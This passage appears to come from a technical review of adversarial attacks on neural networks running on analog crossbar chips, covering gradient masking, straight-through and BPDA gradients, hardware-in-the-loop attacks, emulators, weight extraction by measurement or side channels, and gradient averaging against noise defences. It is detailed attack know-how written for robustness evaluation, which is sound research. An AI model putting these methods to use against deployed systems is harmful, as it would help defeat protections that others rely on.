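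The reversal doesn't occur in every network run on crossbars either. Bhattacharjee and Panda also tested a network whose layers used different numbers of bits, chosen by a method called QUANOS. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.1 on 16×16 crossbars, the transferred attack lowered this network's accuracy by 23.02 points and the informed attack lowered it by 26.51, so the informed attack did more damage, as expected. For the ordinary network, the drops were 48.55 and 47.38 points, respectively.

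### How much of the gain is lost clean accuracy?

Under the stronger, transferred attack, the 16×16 crossbars' advantage at 8/255 is 8.68 points, rather than the 12.00 measured under the informed attack. Some of that advantage comes from errors on clean images. An attack cannot remove more accuracy than the network had, so each platform's clean accuracy must be at least as high as its largest adversarial loss, which is 86.88% for the digital copy and 78.41% for the 16×16 crossbars.

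If PGD at 32/255, a large budget for an undefended network, made both platforms misclassify every image, then clean accuracy equals these minimum values, and subtraction gives the accuracy left at 8/255. The crossbar figures are for the transferred attack.

| Platform | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital copy | 86.88 | 2.91 |
| 16×16 crossbars | 78.41 | 3.12 |
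| 32×32 crossbars | 77.54 | 3.44 |
| 64×64 crossbars | 72.40 | 1.82 |

On this assumption, the fall in clean accuracy explains 8.47 of the 8.68 points, and the 16×16 crossbars keep 0.21 points more accuracy under attack than the digital copy. The 64×64 crossbars have the lowest adversarial loss, so they seem the most robust by that measure, but they have the lowest robust accuracy. The real gain would be larger if the crossbars classified more images correctly under the transferred attack at 32/255 than the digital copy did under the direct attack. The adversarial losses alone don't show whether this happened, so they cannot support the claim of a gain above 10 points.

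Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, extend the same explanation to ordinary digital memory. Small six-transistor memory cells make bit errors when the chip lowers the supply voltage to save energy. They placed such cells in selected layers and found that accuracy under FGSM improved. They attribute the robustness of both kinds of hardware mainly to noise that interferes with creating useful gradients. In the memory experiments, however, they left the bit errors out of the gradient calculation, so the errors cannot have interfered with the gradients.

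These memory experiments used a non-adaptive attack, and the group also chose the layers and the number of error-prone cells based on the network's accuracy under FGSM. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.61 points for one network and 6.14 for the other.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative attack. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
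- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. With no limit, it could turn any image into one from another class.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

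A black-box attack was more effective than a white-box attack against thermometer encoding, which is a sign that the defense hides the gradient. The original paper's white-box attack left the adversarially trained network at 80% accuracy, while adversarial images transferred from another network reduced it to 67%.

Bhattacharjee and Panda's results resemble two of the signs of gradient masking. The transferred attack, computed without the crossbar's errors, beat the informed one, much as a black-box attack can beat a white-box attack when gradients are masked. On the 64×64 crossbars, doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 reduced the accuracy loss from the informed attack from 67.92 to 67.14 points. For CIFAR-100, they report that the accuracy loss from PGD levels off as the budget grows, and interpret this as better resilience to strong attacks. It could equally mean that the attack's search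 had stalled or that accuracy was already near zero.

A network that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a noise-injection defence that passes all five tests but fails once the attack averages its gradients.

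Most of the signs compare one attack with another, so they can miss a fault that all the attacks share. This can easily happen on a chip when every attack is computed on the digital copy, whose gradients are well behaved. In the four-pixel example, the transferred attack lowers the chip's score by 4.6 times the budget, while an attacker who knew the chip would have lowered it by 5.2 times the budget. The signs miss this gap because the transferred attack still grows stronger with the budget and succeeds on every input when the budget has no limit.

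Random sampling doesn't depend on gradients, but it searches very poorly when an image has many pixels. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, equal weights of 0.05 and a budget of 1/255, the sign attack moves the score by 0.60. If each sample instead changes every input by a random amount within the budget, most of the changes cancel, and the best of 100,000 samples moves the score by about 0.03. Random sampling will therefore find no adversarial example for most images, whether or not a better gradient attack would succeed.

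On hardware, the signs can also mislead in the other direction. A black-box attack that queries the chip may beat a white-box attack computed on the digital copy simply because only the black-box attack uses measurements from the chip. The evaluator then knows that the white-box attack was weak, but not whether the chip hides its gradient or only has a different gradient from the copy.

### A current case: the detector that keeps its boxes

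In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) use evidence of this kind to argue that an unusual result is not due to masking. They used PGD to attack object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the things in an image, by lowering the detector's total confidence in its boxes. On ordinary detectors, this makes nearly all the boxes disappear. On EMS-YOLO, a spiking detector, most boxes remained at a budget of 8/255, but almost all of them were wrong, and the detector's accuracy score fell from 0.528 to 0.042. Three other spiking detectors lost their boxes, as ordinary detectors do.

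Kang and Baek call the new failure Quality Corruption and worry that a safety monitor that counts boxes would miss it. Their index for it is the percentage of accuracy lost minus the percentage of boxes lost. The table shows EMS-YOLO under several attacks. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack | Boxes lost (%) | Accuracy lost (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, 2/255 | 75.4 | 59.1 | −16.3 |
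| PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 72.2 | 81.0 | +8.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | 29.0 | 92.0 | +63.0 |
| APGD, 100 steps, 8/255 | 89.0 | 89.4 | +0.4 |

The PGD rows resemble the warning sign about larger budgets. The attack is designed to lower confidence, and a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, yet PGD removed far fewer boxes with the larger budget. The match is inexact because the number of boxes above a confidence threshold differs from total confidence. Still, APGD removed 89.0% of the boxes with the same budget, so ten steps of PGD fell well short of the attack's objective. Kang and Baek say that tests with up to 100 steps rule out poor optimization, but the index dropped from 63.0 to 5.6 in those tests.

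They acknowledge the resemblance to obfuscated gradients and give three reasons to reject it. One is that the number of boxes lost rises steadily with the number of steps. This is good evidence that the gradients carry some information, but it also suggests that ten steps were too few.

A modified attack that also tries to disturb the membrane potentials provides another reason. It removed 2.4 percentage points more accuracy than PGD on EMS-YOLO and had almost no effect on the other spiking detectors. Kang and Baek argue that uninformative gradients could not produce such a selective effect. This rules out gradients with no information, but the larger drop on EMS-YOLO means that ordinary PGD had not found the most damaging perturbation.

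Their remaining argument is that attacks transferred from other detectors did not cause Quality Corruption, whereas under masking a transferred attack often beats a white-box one. But they describe these transfers by the index, which cannot show which attack was stronger because it is near zero both for an attack that does nothing and for one that removes every box and all accuracy. For attacks transferred into EMS-YOLO, the index was −13 or lower, so the percentage of boxes lost exceeded the percentage of accuracy lost by at least 13 points.

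Gradient masking usually matters because it makes a network look safer than it is. That is a minor concern for EMS-YOLO, since ten-step PGD had already removed 92% of its accuracy. The dispute is about how the detector fails. If the boxes survive only because the attack's search was unfinished, they are weak evidence about spiking hardware. Even then, a monitor that counts boxes would still miss the failure.

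Kang and Baek acknowledge that they tested one data set and only one detector that meets their conditions for neuromorphic chips, used no black-box attacks that query the detector, and left the full AutoAttack suite, a standard set of strong attacks, to future work. They also say that the mechanism remains unknown. Their experiments ran on GPUs, so the errors of a physical chip did not affect the result.

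## How is an attack adapted to a chip that cannot compute gradients?

Consider a converter that rounds values between 0 and 1 to 4 bits. It has 16 possible outputs, spaced 1/15 (about 0.067) apart:

Q(v) = round(15v) / 15

Inputs of 0.525 and 0.526 both become 8/15, or about 0.533, so the derivative is zero here, as it is everywhere except at the 15 thresholds where the output jumps. Suppose the rest of the network multiplies the output by 3 and the attacker wants to minimize the result. The chain rule gives a gradient of 3 × 0 = 0, so PGD leaves the input unchanged.

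The straight-through gradient replaces the derivative of Q with 1, as if the converter passed its input on unchanged. The gradient is now 3, so PGD lowers the input. With a step size of 0.01, the first two steps lower the input to 0.515 and then 0.505 without changing the result. The third lowers it to 0.495, which rounds to 7/15, and the result falls by 0.2.

The straight-through gradient is a crude approximation for a single value. With a budget of 6/255, it predicts a fall of 0.07, even though the input could not have reached the threshold. The errors tend to cancel over many values. If an image's values are spread evenly between thresholds, lowering all of them by 0.01 pushes 15% of them across a threshold. Each of those outputs falls by 0.067, so the average output falls by 0.01, as the straight-through gradient predicts. The errors do not cancel in an image with large uniform areas,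 where thousands of values are equally far from a threshold and either all cross it or none do.

Roy and colleagues tested 4-bit input rounding as a comparison for their crossbars. Under PGD at 1/255, a CIFAR-10 network had 55.29% accuracy with rounding and 19.64% without it. Part of this protection may be real, since a change of 1/255 can move only about 6% of evenly spread values across a rounding threshold. But the attack ignored the rounding, so the result doesn't show how much protection would remain against an attack that accounted for the rounding.

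### A stand-in for the backward pass only

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* generalizes the straight-through gradient into backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For any layer without a useful derivative, the attacker finds a smooth function that gives similar outputs. The attacker then runs the forward pass through the real layer but uses the smooth function's derivative in the backward pass. BPDA also works on layers that have a derivative, if the smooth function gives a more useful gradient. This matters for crossbars, where wire resistance makes the derivative hard to calculate even though it exists.

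BPDA runs the real network in the forward pass and uses the stand-in only for the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both passes made the attack completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding. The attacker measures the loss and its slopes at the point the forward pass reaches, and a stand-in there shifts that point away from the one the real network reaches. Even when used correctly, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong.

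Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, use the same idea to train networks for analog chips. Their code computes each layer twice, once exactly and once in a simulator of the chip, and returns

y = y_exact + [ y_chip − y_exact ]

The sum equals the chip's output, but its derivative is that of the exact layer because the software treats the bracket as a constant. An attacker can use the same line of code.

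Feng and colleagues also estimate how far the resulting gradient points in the wrong direction. Let g be the straight-through gradient and g + δ the true one. If δ is unrelated to g, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is roughly

cos θ ≈ ‖g‖ / √( ‖g‖² + ‖δ‖² )

The cosine is 0.89 when δ is half as long as g, 0.71 when they are equally long, and 0.45 when δ is twice as long. The derivation concerns gradients with respect to weights, but the algebra is the same for pixels. The formula also assumes that δ is unrelated to g, and this matters more. If wire resistance weakened every current by a quarter, δ would be −0.25g. The formula would then give a cosine of 0.97, but the true cosine would be 1 because the two gradients would point in the same direction.

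### One step with the chip in the loop

A hardware-in-the-loop attack applies BPDA to the whole chip. Lammie and colleagues describe the procedure in the most detail. One step of PGD runs as follows:

1. The attacker runs the current image through the chip and records the input to every layer, as well as the final class scores.
2. The attacker builds a graph of the same layers in software and overwrites its layer inputs and final scores with the recorded values.
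3. The software computes the gradient by the chain rule, treating each crossbar as an exact multiplication and each converter as if it passed its input on unchanged.
4. The attacker uses this gradient for the usual PGD update.
5. The new image goes to the chip, and the cycle repeats.

The recorded values affect the gradient in two places. The first is the output, where the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is the predicted probability of each class, minus 1 for the correct class. If the chip gives the correct class a probability of 60% and the digital copy gives it 90%, the backward pass with recorded values starts from −0.4 rather than −0.1 for that class, and the gradients for the other classes can differ too. The second is inside the network, where the recorded values determine which neurons pass the gradient back. Many networks set negative values to zero after each layer, and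 no gradient passes through a neuron that is at zero. If a neuron's value is −0.05 on the digital copy and 0.10 on the chip, the gradient passes through it only when the backward pass uses the recorded values.

However, they don't correct the weights, and the gradient of a multiplication with respect to its input depends only on the weights. In the four-pixel classifier described earlier, a backward pass with the intended weights gives the same four signs as the transferred attack. It therefore lowers the score by 0.46 instead of the possible 0.52, no matter how often the attacker runs the chip.

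Roy and colleagues' adaptive attack had this bias because they calculated all derivatives as if the crossbar's multiplications were ideal. Lammie and colleagues reduced it by using estimates of the chip's actual weights in the software graph. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) takes the same approach to training, with a backward pass that multiplies by weights read from the crossbar. Each weight is calculated from the difference between two noisy conductances.

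Some bias remains even with the right weights, because a real device's current is not strictly proportional to its voltage. In the device model that Roy and colleagues adopted, current grows as sinh(V/V₀). With V₀ = 0.25 volts, a value used in earlier work with this model, the slope at 0.25 volts is 54% steeper than near zero, and the current is 18% higher than it would be if the slope had stayed constant. The slope is always positive, so this error alone doesn't change the sign of any entry in the gradient at a layer's own inputs. But it makes some entries too small relative to others, so some sums can change sign when the backward pass adds these entries in earlier layers.

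### Training an emulator

An attacker who has no access to the chip can build an emulator. The best-known example is GENIEx, which Roy and colleagues used for all their crossbars. Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues (2020) built GENIEx by running many combinations of voltages and conductances through HSPICE, a detailed circuit simulator. They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons to reproduce the results.

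Chakraborty and colleagues trained the network to predict only the distortion, as the ratio of ideal to actual current in each column. They didn't train it to predict the currents directly because ordinary networks are poor at multiplying their inputs. If the ideal current is 5 microamperes and the predicted ratio is 1.25, the emulated current is 4 microamperes.

The alternative is an analytical model that includes the resistances but treats every device as linear. Its errors in predicting the non-ideality factor were 7 times as large as GENIEx's at 0.25 volts and about 12.7 times as large at 0.5 volts. At 0.25 volts, it also overestimated a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy loss by 12.34 percentage points, so an attacker who used it would be attacking a less accurate chip than the real one. The model overestimates the loss because it leaves out device nonlinearity, which partly offsets the losses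 in the wires.

To build an emulator like GENIEx, the attacker needs the crossbar's size, its resistances and a model of its devices. Chakraborty and colleagues say that measurements from a real crossbar could replace the simulations. The main difficulty is the amount of computation. For a 64×64 crossbar, which has 4,096 devices, the emulator takes 4,160 inputs (64 voltages and 4,096 conductances) and has about 2.1 million weights. In their standard setting, the chip splits 16-bit weights and inputs into 4-bit pieces, so multiplying one block of weights by one input vector takes 16 crossbar operations, and the emulator must imitate each one. They also generated separate data for crossbars with different sizes and resistances.

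An attack computed with an emulator trained for one kind of crossbar can work poorly against another kind. Roy and colleagues computed PGD images on an emulated crossbar with a non-ideality factor of 0.26 and tested them on two less distorted ones. The table compares each target's accuracy on these images with its accuracy under the non-adaptive attack, both at 1/255.

| Target crossbar | Data set | Accuracy, attack computed on digital copy (%) | Accuracy, attack computed on wrong emulator (%) |
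|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.07 | CIFAR-10 | 17.56 | 43.45 |
| Factor 0.07 | CIFAR-100 | 6.53 | 28.21 |
| Factor 0.14 | CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 31.78 |
| Factor 0.14 | CIFAR-100 | 24.22 | 10.86 |

Roy and colleagues conclude from the first row that an incorrect crossbar model is worse than none in this case. (Their text gives 0.60% for the non-adaptive attack, but their table has 17.56%; 0.60% is the ImageNet figure.) On the crossbar with factor 0.14, the wrong emulator made the attack stronger. The digital copy can be thought of as an emulator with a factor of zero. A target at 0.07 is then much closer to the digital copy than to the emulator at 0.26, while a target at 0.14 is slightly closer to the emulator. This is a rough guide because the factor is only an average, but an attacker who is unsure of the hardware should try both the digital copy and an emulator.

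Even an emulator of the right design may not match a particular chip. GENIEx takes conductances as inputs, so it can reproduce a chip's programming noise only if the attacker supplies that chip's actual conductances. Lammie and colleagues decided against learned emulators because they need a lot of chip-specific data. Operating conditions also change. Klein found that networks trained with one level of noise lost accuracy rapidly when the noise at inference was stronger or weaker, and that varying the noise level during training made them more robust to such changes. An attacker could similarly compute gradients on several emulators with different settings.

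### Emulators with their own derivatives

GENIEx is a neural network, so an attacker could differentiate it instead of assuming ideal multiplication, but Roy and colleagues didn't do this. It might not have helped, because a network that predicts currents accurately can still have inaccurate slopes between its training points. The attacker would also still need a differentiable stand-in for the converters' rounding.

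A model based on device physics may give more reliable slopes. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes each memory device with two equations. Some of the current tunnels through a gap in the device, and some flows through a metal filament. The model is continuous and differentiable, and a crossbar simulator runs it for every device.

The devices in a crossbar also affect one another through the wires, so the simulator has to find a set of voltages x′ that satisfies all the circuit's equations at once, F(x′, x) = 0, for the input voltages x. If F is smooth, the attacker can calculate how the solution changes without differentiating each step of the solver:

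dx′/dx = −(∂F/∂x′)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂x

Finding the solution takes the most computation. *Fast simulation of nonlinear deep resistive networks for energy-based computation* (Osana, Grollier and Querlioz, 2026) speeds up this step for a related kind of hardware, in which the steady voltages of a nonlinear circuit perform the computation. Earlier fast solvers for these circuits could handle only idealized diodes. The paper extends them to realistic components by updating one voltage at a time while holding its neighbours fixed, which reduces each update to an equation with one unknown. The method is meant for designing and training such circuits, but faster simulation would also make attacks faster.

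Exact derivatives of a noisy simulation can be less useful than approximate ones. When Feng and colleagues differentiated through their full chip simulator, the training loss of GPT-2, a small language model, stayed near 4.0. With the straight-through gradient, it fell below 2.0 within the first 1,000 steps. Each iteration took 1.17 seconds with the full gradient and 0.61 seconds with the straight-through gradient. Feng and colleagues attribute the full gradient's failure to passing gradients through noisy operations. The simulator's rounding may have contributed too, because rounding has zero derivatives.

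### Measuring the conductances

An attacker with access to the chip can estimate its weights from measurements. Lammie and colleagues send B known input vectors x_b through a crossbar, record the outputs ỹ_b, and look for the matrix that best explains them:

Ĝ = argmin_G Σ_b ‖ G x_b − ỹ_b ‖₂

Ordinary least squares minimizes the sum of the squared lengths and has a direct solution, Ĝ = ỸXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of X and Ỹ are the inputs and outputs. Lammie and colleagues' printed formula leaves the lengths unsquared, which gives an occasional bad measurement less influence.

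Suppose two of the four-pixel classifier's weights should be 3 and −2, but the chip holds 2.7 and −2.2. The attacker applies the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and measures 2.7, −2.1 and 0.4, which include read noise. No pair of weights fits all three measurements exactly, so the attacker uses the least-squares fit, 2.63 and −2.17. These estimates are much closer to the chip's weights than the intended values are.

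IBM's chip has crossbars with 256 rows and 256 columns, so each column has 256 unknown weights. Without noise, 256 well-chosen inputs would be enough to find them. Lammie and colleagues used 2,000 random inputs per crossbar, and the extra measurements reduce the effect of read noise. If a network filled all 64 crossbars, estimating all the weights once would take 128,000 multiplications.

The method requires access to the inputs and outputs of every crossbar, not just those of the network. Lammie and colleagues got this access through the chip's own software. They suggest that a real attacker could probe the voltages or use a side-channel attack, which infers hidden values from physical traces such as power use. The attacker could record normal operation without choosing the inputs, but this may give poor estimates for some weights. If a row's input is almost always zero, its conductances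 hardly affect the output, and if two inputs always rise and fall together, the measurements show only their combined effect.

The estimate is a single fixed matrix, so it also cannot represent errors that change with the input. It includes only their average over the inputs the attacker used, which may differ from the errors on the image under attack.

Drift makes the estimate less accurate over time, and these attacks are slow. The chip normally processes several images at once, each in a different layer. PGD cannot do this when attacking a single image because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Lammie and colleagues therefore restricted their hardware-in-the-loop attacks to 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. In principle, an evaluator could keep all the layers in use by attacking many images in parallel, since the images don't depend on one another.

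Uniform drift would leave the gradient's direction unchanged, but uneven drift can reverse the signs of small weights. Reprogramming the devices after every image would be impractical, so Lammie and colleagues recommend re-estimating the weights during the attack. The attacker has to balance the time this takes against the error from an outdated estimate.

They also say that the resulting adversarial images are specific to one chip and useless for attacking many. This is probably too strong, since images they computed on a general model of the chip also fooled the real chip.

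### Working from queries alone

An attacker who can see only the network's inputs and outputs can estimate the gradient with finite differences. The attacker raises and lowers one pixel by a small amount h and compares the losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a vector with a 1 for pixel i and zeros elsewhere. This method needs no model of the hardware and avoids the bias that comes from using ideal derivatives. But a CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and 30 steps of PGD take 184,320 queries per image.

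Rounding and noise make it hard to choose h. With the 4-bit quantiser, a small h usually leaves both outputs on the same level, so the estimated slope is zero. If h is 1/30, half the distance between levels, exactly one threshold always lies between the two inputs, and the estimated slope is exactly 1. A larger h also reduces the effect of read noise, but it can miss a bend in the loss.

Noise can cause large errors in the estimated slope. Suppose the loss varies from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 0.01, the true slope is 0.05, and h is 1/255. The random error in the estimated slope is then about 1.8, or 36 times the true slope. The attacker would need about 1,300 repetitions just to reduce the error to the size of the slope, or about 8 million queries for one gradient.

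Random search, as in the Square Attack, does not estimate gradients but still needs many queries. Roy and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per CIFAR image on the digital copy and only 30 on the emulated crossbar, because emulation was slow. Thirty queries make a weak attack even on the digital copy, where they left a CIFAR-10 network with 67.50% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, whereas 1,000 queries at half that limit left 9.29%. On a noisy chip, random search also tends to keep changes that seemed to help only because of noise in a single reading, unless the attacker repeats the measurements.

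An attacker can also use queries to train a substitute network. Roy and colleagues recorded the emulated crossbar's class scores for a set of images, trained three networks of different depths to reproduce them, and ran PGD on those networks. The attacker can compute the substitutes' gradients directly, and needs to query the chip only for the training set rather than for every image attacked. This attack was much stronger than one using substitutes trained on the digital copy's scores. It fails when the substitutes match the chip's scores on the recorded images but their gradients differ from the chip's.

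Drift is harder to correct with queries alone, because the attacker cannot measure the conductances again. According to Lammie and colleagues, an attacker can compensate for drift only by knowing exactly when the chip was programmed. An attacker who trained substitutes could instead retrain them on new scores, which would require another round of queries.

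## How should an attack handle noise that differs from pass to pass?

Because of read noise, a hardware-in-the-loop attack gets a slightly different gradient each time it runs the same image through the chip. When the noise in a gradient entry is much larger than the signal, the sign that PGD takes from that entry is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

Averaging over noise, or expectation over transformation (EOT), makes the sign more reliable. Before each step, the attacker runs the current image n times and averages the gradients:

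ĝ(x) = (1/n) Σₜ ∇ₓL( f(x; zₜ), y )

Here zₜ is the noise on pass t, and f(x; zₜ) is the network's output on that pass. The method works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes. The attacker therefore follows the gradient of the chip's average loss without needing to know the noise on any particular pass.

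### How many passes are enough?

Suppose one entry of the gradient has normally distributed noise and a mean 0.2 times the standard deviation of that noise. Averaging n independent passes divides the standard deviation by √n, so the sign of the average is right with probability Φ(0.2√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table gives a pixel's average shift in the right direction, as a share of the budget, over many PGD steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, assuming that the average gradient stays the same.

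| Passes per step | Probability of the right sign | Share of the budget used (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 47 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 94 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 99 |

Smaller steps have a similar effect to averaging, because steps in the wrong direction cancel out before the pixel reaches the edge of the budget. With one pass per step and a step size of 0.5/255, the pixel would use 83% of the budget on average, but only after a few hundred steps. An attack that takes a few large steps without averaging is therefore especially weak on a noisy chip.

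These figures assume that the noise on one pass is unrelated to the noise on the next. But read noise includes slow fluctuations, so passes made in quick succession share some of their noise. If the noise on any two passes has a correlation of 0.1, the probability of getting the right sign never exceeds 0.74, however many passes the attacker averages. Spreading the passes over a longer period would reduce the correlation, but the chip would also drift more.

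### What averaging did to a noise defence

Parametric noise injection is a software defence that adds noise similar to read noise. It replaces each value v in a layer with v + αη, where η is a new random number on every pass and training sets the noise strength α. The noise can be added to the weights, like read noise, or to the layer's outputs, like noise from a chip's amplifiers.

Popovic and colleagues tested this defence in 2022 on a ResNet-50 image classifier with 100 ImageNet classes. They trained it on adversarial examples, with and without the noise, and attacked it with a perturbation size of 4/255. PGD took ten steps, and the averaged attacks used 25 passes for each gradient. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks with one noise strength per layer.

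| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, averaged | PGD | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12 | 61.72 | – | 50.94 | – |
| Noise in weights | 82.02 | 71.24 | 60.64 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| Noise in layer outputs | 82.08 | 67.32 | 56.90 | 55.12 | 42.64 |

Under plain PGD, noise in the weights appeared to add 9.66 points of robust accuracy. With averaging, the noisy network's robust accuracy was 6.44 points lower than that of the network without noise, although the defence had shown none of the five warning signs. Popovic and colleagues tested ten noisy versions of ResNet-50 at two budgets, and all ten had lower robust accuracy under averaged PGD than the network without noise.

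One of those versions, with a separate noise strength for each weight, still looked 1.14 points better than the network without noise under averaged FGSM at 4/255, but it was 2.94 points worse under averaged PGD. A single-step attack can therefore make noise look more helpful than it is, even when the attack's gradient is good.

It is less clear why the noise did harm. It may have weakened the attacks used in training, as thermometer encoding did, so that the network learned less from them. With five restarts, the averaged attack also used 1,250 gradients per image, compared with 50 for plain PGD. Popovic and colleagues didn't give plain PGD the same number of passes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra damage plain PGD could have done with more, smaller steps. They also warn that averaging may not uncover every case of obfuscated gradients.

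### Does averaging find the best attack?

The longest dispute over that warning concerns DiffPure, a software defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025), DiffPure's inventors reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack that calculates gradients through the whole defence and averages them over many passes. This attack reduced accuracy to 45.83% on 512 test images, and adding steps or passes did not lower it further.

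Liu and Wei cite an experiment in which accuracy fell to 16.8% once the attacker controlled the randomness. They divide measured robustness into a part that remains when the noise is fixed and a part that exists only because the attack and the test use different noise. They call the second part gradient masking and say that averaging cannot remove it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also gives the attacker the exact noise values. It reports that the defence loses most of its robustness only when the attacker knows all of those values, and concludes that randomness plays a critical role in keeping the defence robust.

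The two interpretations differ on whether an attacker who cannot know the noise could do much better than 45.83%. Suppose ten noise patterns are equally likely and each has its own successful perturbation, which fails on the other nine. An attacker who knows the pattern always succeeds, but one who must choose a perturbation beforehand succeeds 10% of the time, and better gradients would not raise that rate. If instead one perturbation works on all ten patterns and the averaged attack misses it, the defence is masking a weakness that a better attack could exploit.

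Nobody can know the read noise of a future pass, so the relevant attacker for a physical chip is one without the noise values. A result like 16.8% would therefore understate a chip's resistance to a single attempt. The quantity to estimate is the average accuracy under the attacker's best single perturbation, which lies between the accuracy with known noise and the accuracy under any attack actually run.

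Averaging gradients over passes can miss a perturbation that fools the network on many of them. Suppose brightening a pixel fools the network on half the passes and darkening it fools the network on the other half. The average gradient is zero, even though either change would work half the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar "gradient dilemma" in attacks on diffusion-based defences. Its attack avoids the problem by concentrating on the noise patterns under which the defence is vulnerable.

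The usual cross-entropy loss can also give too much weight to passes that the network already misclassifies. If the correct class has a probability of 90% on one pass and 10% on another, the loss gradients with respect to that class's logit are −0.1 and −0.9, so the second, already misclassified pass gets nine times the weight. An attacker who wants errors on as many passes as possible should put more weight on passes close to the decision boundary.

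Attackers who have no gradients can repeat each query and average the results. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports tests of several randomized defences against the Square Attack, averaging up to ten queries at each of 1,000 steps. The attack succeeded on almost 80% of images against one earlier defence and on 70% against two others. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defence, which multiplies the class scores by a random factor, because a wide range of factors takes more queries to average out. But a positive factor never changes which class has the highest score, so this kind of defence makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove any.

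Attackers can sometimes do better than averaging the results of repeated queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) considers a defence that returns a high value with probability p and a low value otherwise. The high value always rises with the true loss, so an attacker can repeat the query until both values appear and minimize the larger one. If p is 0.1, 29 queries reveal the high value with 95% probability. The paper therefore recommends a version of the defence without randomness.

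*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) illustrates what evaluators now report for a defence that uses randomness: results for a version of AutoAttack with averaging, PGD with increasing numbers of steps, transferred images and the Square Attack. Accuracy under PGD kept falling as the number of steps grew, which the paper treats as consistent with informative gradients. The pixel example shows that this is also consistent with noisy gradients, because extra steps can average out some of the noise. The Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 86.81% to 81.81%, but noise also misleads random search, so this result is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

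### Noise that each chip keeps

Averaging over passes removes only fresh noise, not programming noise. The gradient on one pass of a particular chip can be written as

g + δ + zₜ

where g is the digital copy's gradient, δ is the change caused by that chip's fixed errors, and zₜ is fresh noise. Averaging makes zₜ shrink and leaves g + δ, which is what an attacker with access to the chip wants. Without access, the attacker can simulate many chips with different errors and average over those instead.

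Averaging over simulated chips doesn't improve an attack on a linear classifier whose weight errors average zero, because the chips' average weights are the same as the digital copy's. Suppose a pixel's intended weight is 1 and programming errors have a standard deviation of 1. The weight is then positive on 84% of chips. An attack in the digital copy's direction lowers the score by 1.00 times the budget on average, compared with 1.17 times for an attacker who measures each chip. Averaging can help only if the errors have a consistent bias or the network is nonlinear.

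The best-known attack on fixed errors in resistive memory measures a single chip rather than averaging over many. Lv, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced it as *VADER*, and their longer *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (2023) explains the procedure. The attacker first computes an ordinary adversarial image with PGD, then measures which weights on the chip deviate from their intended values. The algorithm chooses the pixel where the chip's gradient differs most from the digital copy's and changes that pixel in small steps. If the chip still classifies the image correctly, the algorithm adds another pixel, up to ten.

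In simulation, this attack succeeded against adversarially trained networks on nearly 100% of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, while PGD succeeded far less often. To test whether the hardware knowledge mattered, Lv and colleagues ran the same pixel search using the digital copy's gradient instead of the difference. This version did only slightly better than PGD.

That control is important because the extra pixels give the attack more freedom than PGD has. The published algorithm limits how many pixels it changes but not how much it changes each one. The success rate also includes images that the chip misclassifies without an attack.

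It is also odd to choose the pixel where the chip and the digital copy differ most, because that pixel may have little effect on the chip's score. In the four-pixel classifier used earlier, they differ most at pixel 3, where the chip's weight is −0.2 and the intended weight is 1. Changing pixel 3 moves the chip's score far less than changing pixel 1, whose weight is 2.7. Lv and colleagues argue that the chip's own gradient is too close to the digital copy's to identify the pixels most sensitive to hardware errors. But an attacker only needs pixels that change the chip's answer, and their comparison leaves out a search that uses the chip's own gradient. The experiment therefore shows that knowing one chip's errors can be very valuable, but not that the difference in gradients is the best way to use that knowledge.

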